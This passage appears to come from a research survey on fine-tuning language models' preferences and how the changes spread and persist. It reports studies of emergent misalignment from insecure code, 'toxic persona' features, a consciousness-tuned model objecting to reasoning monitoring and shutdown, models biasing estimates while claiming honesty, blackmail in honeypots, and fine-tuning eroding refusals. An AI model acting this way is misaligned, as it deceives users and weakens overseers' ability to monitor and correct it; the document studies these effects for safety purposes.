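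|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant abstracts | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Incident postmortems | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |
| Reliable gains, out of 28 | 0 | 25 | 10 | not applicable |

Asking for effort clearly worked, so the tasks and judges were sensitive enough to detect a difference. The request also lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and postmortems by 66, while the preferred outcome added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 to postmortems.

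The test has limited power for any single model and task. Each of the 28 combinations has 300 comparisons, so after correcting for 28 tests, the interval extends about nine percentage points each way, and the test would usually miss a true win rate of 55%. The pooled result is much more precise. The upper limit of its interval is 53.6%, or 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for asking for effort. On average, then, a preferred outcome had at most about 13% of the effect of asking for effort.

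Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A wider gap between the two utilities did not raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did no better than a competition with no stated outcome. Reasoning before writing made no difference in the essay task. The models also had room to improve, because the request for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt. The high-utility prompt won only 48.6% of its comparisons with that same prompt.

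The harmful outcomes are harder to fit into this picture, because they lowered the quality of the work even after the experimenters had removed refusals. A promised consequence can therefore affect how well a model writes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, instead of taking them from each model's own ranking. The effect may come from that training rather than from a general link between utility and effort. Alternatively, effort may drop only for outcomes that a model ranks below "no change", and in three of the four domains even the low-ranked outcome saved lives. Fitting utilities for the harmful causes and "no change" along with the other outcomes would help to separate these explanations.

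Slama and colleagues found slightly more in their own test of performance, but no consistent pattern. On BoolQ, two models were more accurate when the work benefited recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In one of the positive results, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Under a rule the researchers set in advance, positive results in two of the five models counted as weak evidence.

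They also gave the models tools for web search and programming and tested them on 53 simple tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants, and 16 security challenges from Cybench. They compared the five most preferred recipients with the five least preferred, running each task five times per recipient, for a total of 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs per group. No model showed a significant difference between the groups. If a model solves 80% of the tasks and the runs are independent, a difference has to reach about 3 percentage points on GAIA or 5.5 on Cybench to be significant. The tests were therefore too small to detect an effect the size of the one on BoolQ, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge.

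Persistence is another measure of effort. Betley and colleagues asked models to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. The average number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient (0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers excluded refusals from the count, so the correlations don't simply reflect unwillingness to start.

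This is evidence against the null results, but it is imprecise. GPT-5.5's results cover 15 conditions, so a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.81. The correlation might also arise because a model that finds a transfer suspicious both stops early and rates the recipient lower.

Another experiment in *Value Leakage* gives the model direct control over the outcome. The user asks for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates toward the good cause to some degree. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. In its summarized reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started from 54 million and worked down to 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

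The contrast suggests that preferences influence a model's behaviour mainly when it can determine the outcome by making a choice, such as what to recommend, which number to give or whether to try again. In a writing competition, the model can affect the outcome only by writing better. Slama and colleagues propose that training for helpfulness may make models perform well regardless of who benefits, or that the measured preferences may be learned associations too weak to affect performance. Under either explanation, advice and discrete decisions are the best places to look for the effects of an edited preference.

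Effort can still be tested after fine-tuning by promising a model different outcomes and comparing how well it writes for each. Texts should be compared only within the same model, because training on answer letters may itself change how a model writes. The most informative outcomes to promise are pairs whose preference order training has reversed. If the original model wrote equally well for both outcomes and the tuned model writes better for the one it now prefers, training has created a new incentive.

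### After training on a value survey

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, fine-tuned models on short survey answers and then tested them on decisions in other settings. They wrote 594 statements about psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include achievement, security and conformity. The model rated each statement from 1 to 6 for how much it motivated the model. For each value, they trained one copy of the model to rate every statement about that value 1 and to give its original ratings for the rest. They trained a control copy on the original ratings for all the statements.

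The training mainly affected ratings for the chosen value. Average ratings of new statements about that value fell by 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B. Ratings for other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The main behavioural test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdict that a strong or weak commitment to that value would favour. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. The value is security, and a weaker commitment to it favours the verdict that the writer was wrong to refuse. Two people checked 290 of the labels and generally found them reasonable.

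Nie and colleagues summarized the change in the model's verdicts as

$$\text{Gain} = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

where each Δp is the tuned model's probability for a verdict minus the control's. "Low" and "high" mark the verdicts that fit a weak and a strong commitment, and "other" is the remaining verdict. If 10 percentage points move from the high verdict to the low one, the gain is 20%. If they move to the remaining verdict, it is 15%. The gain is thus up to twice as large as the share of probability that moved. The next table gives average gains, where positive numbers indicate a shift in the intended direction.

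| Value that training lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

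Five of the seven values carried over in all three models. But the shift in survey answers predicted the size of the shift in verdicts poorly. The three models' survey ratings fell by similar amounts, while their average gains in verdicts differed by a factor of more than three. Qwen's high average depends heavily on security. Without that value, it drops to about 9.5%, slightly below Llama's 10.2%.

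Conformity failed in every model, although its ratings fell as intended. Nie and colleagues traced this partly to wording. Three quarters of the conformity statements used terms of restraint such as "follow" and "obey", and few described something to pursue. When they rewrote the statements in terms of action and retrained the models, the gains became positive in all three (3.6%, 2.8% and 2.0%). Rewriting the statements for three other values in terms of restraint reduced their gains. In Qwen, the gain for universalism fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

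Wording may have the same influence in training on outcomes. Texts such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" describe an outcome but no action. If so, training on "The government funds a programme that cuts poverty by 10%" might affect a model's decisions more. The panel would have to vote on the new wording, because it may judge the programme differently from its result.

Nie and colleagues also compared their method with DPO on the same underlying statements, and DPO produced average changes of only 1.1%, −3.6% and 0.3%. For these models, supervised training on single ratings carried over better than training on contrasting texts.

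A verdict on a stranger's loan is a judgement, so it belongs with the first of the four behaviours. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures, comes closer to testing action. The model chooses a character's actions over a series of scenes, trying to reach goals and score points, while the benchmark tracks power-seeking and harmful acts. Training against achievement lowered the game score in all three models, by 7.3 points for Qwen, 3.1 for Llama and 9.6 for Falcon, and also lowered total ethical violations. General tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no severe loss of ability, which makes it less likely that the models simply played worse.

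Training against power had no consistent effect. The benchmark's measure of power fell by 1.7 in Falcon, stayed the same in Qwen and rose by 5.5 in Llama. The survey statements were mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the benchmark records power-seeking during play. As in the economic games of Lu and colleagues, behaviour did not always move in the intended direction, even though the trained and tested preferences had the same name.

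These results show that training on one-digit answers can affect decisions in other settings. The evidence is stronger for verdicts than for sequences of actions. Both tests offer fixed options, and neither measures effort or requires the model to give something up for an outcome.

### Larger stakes and agents with tools

Preference fine-tuning usually relies on hypothetical questions about small sums, while the decisions that matter most may involve far more money. Testing whether the training generalizes to larger sums requires a target that specifies the right choice at both scales. Suppose that, under the target, a gain of x dollars has a value of √x. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has a value of 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a certain $25. By the same rule, an even chance of $100,000 or nothing is worth a certain $25,000, so the model should treat an even chance of any prize as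 equal to a certain quarter of it.

Suppose the original model requires 45% of the prize at every scale. After training on prizes of up to $100, it accepts 25% for small prizes but still requires 40% for a prize of $100,000. The shift is 20 percentage points for small prizes and 5 for the large one, so the transfer ratio is 0.25. It would also help to test prizes between these extremes. If the effect of training fades steadily as prizes grow, the model has probably learned something tied to the trained amounts. An abrupt change might instead mean that a large sum triggers a different habit, such as advising caution.

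Buchanan and Foster's target would not suit such a test. For a certain return μ, in percent, their utility is μ − βμ², which reaches its maximum at 1/(2β), or about 111% with their β of 0.0045. Above that return, utility falls as the gain grows, so a model that followed the formula perfectly would choose a smaller certain gain over a larger one. Their portfolios stay well below this point, and they did not test larger stakes.

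A tester can observe several kinds of behaviour in one task by giving an agent tools. For example, a model trained on the panel's votes could divide $10,000 among grant applicants. Two of the applicants would campaign on opposite sides of the carbon tax. Their applications would be equally good, and the tester would swap the causes between them from run to run. The original model and a copy trained on its own preferences would do the same task.

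Suppose the supporters of the tax receive 58% of the money that goes to these two applicants when the copy decides, and 49% when the tuned model does. If training on the panel's votes lowered how often the model picked the tax in forced choices from 70% to 40%, the transfer ratio is 9/30, or 0.3. Unlike the final allocation, the log of tool calls shows which applications the agent opened, how long it searched for evidence on each side, and whether it retried a failed payment. An agent could divide the money evenly after investigating only one of the two applicants.

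Two further conditions help interpret the result. One includes a clearly weaker application to test whether the agent responds to quality at all. The other instructs the agent to set aside its own views. If the gap between the tuned model and the copy disappears under that instruction, a developer can control the new preference with a sentence in the prompt. If the gap persists, the preference affects the agent's work even when the user has explicitly ruled it out.

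## Predicting and limiting how widely the change spreads

Training on a panel's votes could also change behaviour unrelated to policy. A model that learns to oppose a carbon tax might become harsher toward users or more willing to mislead them. A developer wants the new preference to reach essays and actions but usually wants everything else unchanged. The best evidence on unwanted spread comes from experiments that trained models on harmful examples.

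### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which users asked for ordinary programming help and every reply contained only code with a security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

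The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers on other subjects, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a set of open questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Some of the questions invite extreme answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often it would do harm in ordinary use.

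The rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model, from close to zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Among the models in the original experiments, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most clearly, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Later work reviewed by Betley and colleagues found it even in small chat models, across a range of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A null result from one small model and one dataset is therefore weak evidence about other models.

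Control models help to identify the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code alone doesn't explain it. A general loss of refusals doesn't explain it either, because models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned in the same way, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The most informative control model was trained on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class, and it did not become broadly misaligned.

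Since the code was the same, the difference probably comes from what it implies about the assistant's intent, as Betley and colleagues suggest. An assistant that puts a flaw in a user's program without telling them is careless or hostile, while one that supplies the flaw on request is helpful. The wording of a forced choice might matter for the same reason. Training a model to choose a government shutdown implies something about the model if the prompt asks which outcome it prefers, but only that it knows the panel if the prompt asks which outcome a panel chose.

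Even training on numbers can cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting examples with the instruction removed. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions imitated the format of the training data. Models trained on sequences from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

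Answer format similarly affected the insecure-code models. When test questions required answers as Python strings, misalignment increased in all the models, including some that had seemed unaffected. For the same reason, a tester who checks a preference-tuned model only in ordinary conversation could miss side effects, so tests should also present questions about honesty or harm as forced choices between "A" and "B".

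Stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem. Betley and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The copies started to write different code before step 40, and their alignment started to differ at about step 40. After that, the copy trained on insecure code kept getting both better at its task and more misaligned.

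### A change of character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's internal activations. They first reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

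Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became misaligned in many of the domains, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. They infer that broad misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They then took the following steps.

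1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after training on bad advice and ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased.
2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and added each to the original model's activations, to see which ones produced misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models, to see whether the misaligned answers became rarer.
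4. They read the pretraining texts that activated these features most strongly.

Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character that habitually gives bad advice, because this makes the training answers more likely and so lowers the loss. The character's other habits then appear in answers about other subjects. Some of the reasoning models trained on bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

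The researchers selected these features for their effect on misalignment, so the steering results alone don't show that the character existed before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by extracting a persona from the model before that training. It also compares the effect of changing this persona with the effect of changing an equal number of random directions.

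"Toxic persona" also doesn't fully describe what the models learned. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Training on obviously bad advice activated the sarcasm features and led to more satirical answers than training on subtly bad advice. Two training sets can therefore have different side effects even if both contain incorrect advice.

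### Why broad misalignment can be easier to learn

Even if one general trait explains the training data, a model might learn to show it only on the trained subject. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. They added a KL divergence penalty for changing its answers about other subjects. The penalty covered good and bad advice on topics such as finance, structured like the medical examples.

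| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Mixed 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| With a penalty on change elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

If the original model gave no such answers, the transfer ratio is about 40/60, or 0.67, without the penalty and 0 with it. Mixing in good advice was much less effective. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned, and at lower proportions it learned neither kind of misalignment well.

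Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow and general models as solutions to the same training problem. The general one had a lower loss on the medical examples, even after they scaled each change to its best size, and usually needed a smaller change to the model to get there. They also added noise to the trained adapter x:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

Here y is perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow model's loss increased faster as ε grew. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

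It is odd that a model which gives bad advice about everything should do better on medical questions than one that specializes in them. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions first, and that cross-entropy heavily punishes the few it misses. Suppose the general model always gives the trained answer a probability of 0.80. The narrow model gives it 0.85 on the 95% of questions that it recognizes and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.808. Its average loss is nevertheless

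$$-0.95\ln(0.85) - 0.05\ln(0.01) \approx 0.38$$

compared with 0.22 for the general model. Another participant objects that models easily recognize medical questions and so should rarely miss one. The explanation is therefore uncertain, although the measured differences in loss, size and stability stand without it.

For forced choices with soft targets, the same mistake would increase the loss much less. Suppose the panel's share for A is 70% and the original model's probability is 40%. If the tuned model fails to recognize the question and answers as before, its loss is 0.79, compared with a minimum of 0.61. The increase is 0.18, compared with 4.4 for a missed question in the medical example. The model should also recognize forced-choice questions easily, since their prompts contain the same instruction to answer with one letter. If this explanation is right, training on forced choices puts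 less pressure on a model to adopt a general solution.

### New preferences after claims of consciousness

Training data can have wide effects without being harmful. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious and have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They tested 20 preferences that the training examples did not mention.

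The model trained to claim to be a conscious AI sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, said it wanted a lasting memory and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. The largest shifts concerned self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its thoughts. Its stated wish for a physical body and its attitude to red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, did not clearly change, so a uniform tendency to want more of everything would not explain the pattern. Chua and colleagues also trained control models, including one that claimed to be a toaster and one that claimed to be a conscious human. The model that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI.

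The new preferences had some effect on the model's work. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, the model sometimes openly added clauses that limited the monitoring. The researchers did not observe it sabotaging any task. It acted on the preferences only when a prompt invited it to, though the researchers acknowledge that they ran few tests of behaviour.

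Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions but less strongly. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), which trained models on texts about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, also reports that side effects vary with the base model. Different parts of cooperative behaviour, such as how firmly a model commits to an answer and how accurate it remains when a user disagrees, did not change together across its models.

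One explanation is that claims of consciousness often accompany a desire for survival and privacy in human writing, so training a model to make the claim also strengthens those desires. The model may also be playing the role of a conscious AI. A system prompt telling GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning to act as if it were conscious mostly shifted its preferences in the same directions as fine-tuning, and much further. This experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning produced a milder version of the same role.

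This case resembles preference fine-tuning because the side effects are preferences. But the model learned them from direct statements about itself, which reveal more about a speaker than a choice between two policies does.

### What this implies for forced choices

Few speakers would give an answer with a hidden security flaw unless they were careless or hostile. But almost any speaker could prefer a rate rise to a shutdown, and no single partisan character fits the citizen assembly's mixed panel. The broad effects of training on insecure code are therefore not evidence that training on balanced forced choices will have broad effects.

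Keeping the answers short offers less protection. Training on number sequences caused emergent misalignment, and in the experiments of Nie and colleagues, training on one-digit ratings changed verdicts on strangers' disputes. In each of these training sets, as in the insecure code, a single trait explains most of the data. The numbers came from a model instructed to be evil, and the ratings for one value were always 1. When Jo trained a model on the varied answers of real survey respondents, its free text did not visibly change. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the role of a single trait is a hypothesis, but a developer can test it before any training.

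The test is to find out whether some character predicts the panel's votes better than the original model does. The tester tells the original model to answer as a character c and records its probabilities, P_c, along with those it gives without the instruction, P_0. Averaged over the training questions, the reduction in loss is

$$\Delta_c = \left\langle p\,\ln\frac{P_c(A)}{P_0(A)} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{P_c(B)}{P_0(B)} \right\rangle$$

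where p is the panel's share for A. If Δ_c is well above zero, adopting the character would be an easy way for the model to lower its loss.

Suppose that option A is always the conservative one, the original model picks it half the time and a stock conservative character picks it 80% of the time. If 80% of the panel picks A on every question, Δ_c is 0.19, so the character fits the votes better than the original model does. If the panel splits evenly, Δ_c is −0.22, and adopting the character would increase the loss. Δ_c is zero when about 66% of the panel picks A. For a milder conservative, it would reach zero at a lower share, so the tester should try mild versions of each character too. Prompts can also have stronger effects than training, as they did on GPT-4.1's claims of consciousness, so Δ_c helps to rank the likely side effects but doesn't predict their size.

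A balanced panel would not rule out characters that have no political side. Forced-choice prompts often ask what the model itself would prefer, and the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used include gifts of money to "you". Training on thousands of decisive answers to such questions might strengthen the character of an AI with wants of its own. A tester can check this by asking about shutdown, memory and monitoring before and after training, in both forced choices and free text. The control is again the copy trained on its own original preferences.

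Comparisons of answers on neutral subjects, such as recipes or travel plans, may also reflect the opinions of the people who judged them. To test this, a developer can train one model on neutral comparisons from Chile and another on ones from Britain, then compare both models with opinion surveys from both countries. If the judges' opinions carried over, each model should move closest to the opinions of the country its data came from. If one model matches both countries better than the other model does, the more likely cause is a difference in the amount or quality of the data.

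A side effect may appear in a model's activations before it appears in its answers. When Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples, measurable misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Someone editing a model's preferences could compare feature activations on unrelated prompts before and after training, looking for increases in features that respond to partisan speech or complaints about being controlled. An increase would justify further tests but wouldn't prove that behaviour has changed.

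### Helping the change spread

Training on correct answers alone may carry over poorly, even to very similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) addresses a failure in which Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. The tests were honeypots, scenarios that offer the model a tempting way to misbehave, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of them on average.

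The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers that resisted the temptation. They produced a second set of answers by instructing the model that wrote them to value things like honesty and established rules, then removed the instruction before training. These answers were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong. In another training set, the user faced the ethical problem instead of the AI, and Claude gave advice.

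| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on answers without the additional reasoning removed about a third of the misbehaviour, and including the reasoning raised that to more than 85%. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a 28th of the tokens, and led to better results on a broader, automated test of alignment. That test matters because the dilemmas closely resembled the honeypots, so success on the honeypots might have been only a narrow fix.

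The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the instruction to value honesty could have changed the answers in other ways. The quality of the advice also mattered. As the last step in producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it intends Claude to have. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

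The panel's simulated citizens could likewise explain their votes, and a developer could train the model on the explanations as well as the letters. To test whether the explanations matter, the developer can train two models on identical votes against a carbon tax, one with explanations that object to higher household bills and the other with explanations that express distrust of federal power. The first model should then favour a federal programme that pays part of every heating bill, an outcome absent from the training data, and the second should not. If both models rank the programme the same way, they have learned little from the explanations. If they differ, the developer can compare their rankings with the panel's own vote on the programme to see which explanation fits the panel better.

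Explanations are also written in a particular voice, so they could increase the risk of a character shift. Having one writer restate all the citizens' reasons in plain, uniform language should reduce that risk, though it might also remove details that explain the votes.

A developer can also teach intended values through documents before training the model on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the texts and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they did not target the test scenarios. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions.

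Documents taught the constitution's content more reliably than chats did, but a model can learn to describe a set of values without adopting it. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. If a model is trained on documents about a citizen panel, a tester should therefore ask it both what the panel would choose and what it prefers itself. If only the answers about the panel improve, the model has learned facts about the panel and kept its own preferences.

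More varied training prompts also helped, even when the user's request stayed the same. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to conversations used for safety training. Although the tools were useless for the requests, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots. The equivalent for preference fine-tuning would be to put the same comparison in a survey, a donor's request and an agent's task, and to hold out a fourth setting for testing.

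These results come from one company's models and concern rules against serious misconduct. A preference about interest rates may be harder to spread to other behaviour, because the model learned much less in pretraining about which behaviours go with it.

### Keeping the change narrow

A prompt can keep training from strengthening an unwanted trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code under a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. When the prompt was removed after training, the models rarely gave misaligned answers. The prompt works like the teacher's request in Betley and colleagues' control experiment, because it explains the bad code without any lasting change in the assistant's character.

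This can work because the soft-target loss has zero slope when the model's probability equals the panel's share. If a prompt has already raised the probability to that share, training changes nothing.

The method can suppress one trait and keep another. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, using half of a set of 3,372 instructions, and evaluated it on the other half. When the training prompts asked for the unwanted brevity, the trained model was almost as playful as after ordinary training but showed almost none of the brevity. But the prompt can be too strong. In one case, it drew out more of a trait than the training answers contained, and training then reduced the trait.

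A trait that no longer appears by default may still be easy to bring out. System prompts such as "You are evil" made the inoculated code models misaligned again, and prompts about writing insecure or even secure code did so to some degree.

Inoculating prompts can block the intended effect of preference fine-tuning as well as its side effects. If every training prompt reads "Answer as this panel would", the model may learn to match the panel only when a prompt names it. An inoculating prompt should therefore name the side effect, such as a hostile tone toward one party, but not the panel or its policy preferences.

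A penalty on change outside the domain gives the developer more direct control, but its effect depends on which texts it covers. If it covers texts about honesty, medical advice and the model's own wishes, but not essays about taxes and elections, it would protect other behaviour while still allowing the model's opinions on policy to change. Comparing several collections of texts would show how much the choice matters.

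A weak penalty can hide a broad change without preventing it. Some of the models that Turner and colleagues trained with a smaller penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but did so once the researchers scaled up the trained weights. The same check is easy for any preference-tuned model. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W for the tuned ones, the tester builds

$$W_s = W_0 + s\,(W - W_0)$$

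Multiplying the weight change from training by s = 1 gives the tuned model. The tester raises s to 1.5 or 2 and repeats the questions about honesty, harm and the model's own wishes. If new side effects appear while the answers remain coherent, training had probably started to change that behaviour, but the penalty had kept the change too small for the first test to detect. The copy trained on its own original preferences should be scaled the same way, because enlarging any change to the weights may eventually damage a model.

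Some side effects can be removed with little further training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Training on a different subject can therefore suppress the broad misalignment but leave some of the original tendency to write insecure code. This is a flaw when the trained behavior is harmful, but it may suit a developer who wants to keep a trained preference and remove its side effects.

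## Testing whether the change lasts under later training and prompting

Further training that removes a side effect can also remove the preference the developer wanted. The developer therefore needs to know how much of the change remains after training for another purpose, such as mathematics, and under prompts that assign the model a role or argue with it.

### The share retained

The basic test measures the model's agreement with the panel, applies a later change that has nothing to do with the panel, and measures again. Suppose the model agreed with the panel on 73% of the test questions before the edit, 91% after it, and 82% after further training on mathematics. The share retained is

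$$\frac{82-73}{91-73} = 0.5$$

so half of the edit is left. With 2,550 independent questions, the 95% interval for this share runs from about 40% to 60%. Chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, add further uncertainty, so the tester should repeat the later training several times.

The later change might also have shifted the agreement of an unedited model. To correct for this, the tester applies the same change to the copy trained on the model's original preferences, then divides the difference between the two models after the change by the difference before it. The numbers in this example are invented.

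| Later change | Edited model | Control copy | Share retained, ignoring the control | Share retained, using the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Training on mathematics | 82% | 76% | 50% | 33% |
| Training on the opposite votes | 62% | 57% | −61% | 28% |
| A prompt that assigns a persona | 70% | 58% | −17% | 67% |

Two thirds of the difference between the edited model and the control remains under the persona. The edited model's agreement fell below its original level, but that alone doesn't show that the persona wiped out the edit, because the persona lowered the control's agreement too, by 15 points.

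Agreement can also fall because the model's answers have become less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how stable a model's ratings were when it answered the same question repeatedly in the same persona. Fine-tuning on harmless code reduced this stability by an average of 60% across four model families. Most of the ratings that varied did so by only one point, so the answers mostly stayed close to a steady value. Suppose an edited model gives the panel's favourite a probability of 95% on every question, and later training lowers this to 80%. With one sampled answer per question, agreement falls from 95% to 80%, although the model still favours the same outcomes. Sampling several answers per question distinguishes this loss of consistency from a change in the model's ranking.

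When later training removes an edit, the model may move to a third ranking instead of returning to the old one. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model whose answer to a factual question had been edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further fine-tuning, it answered "London". A tester can check for this in preferences by refitting the utilities and comparing them with both the old utilities and the target. If the weight on both has fallen, the model has moved to a third ranking.

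### Ordinary training on other tasks

Early work on refusals suggested that they might not survive later training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass through ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and counted how many answers received GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating.

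| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Nothing in these datasets was meant to teach harmful behaviour. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not always do so. A retention test should therefore vary the settings of the later training as well as its subject. The figures don't show what share of the safety training's effect was retained, because they don't include the rates for the same models before that training.

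Later work suggests that other traits can be more stable than refusals. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and measured its agreement with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. After larger amounts, the traits drifted least under a KL penalty or ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training. Inoculation prompting made the model more resistant to attacks but did not reduce this drift compared with ordinary supervised training.

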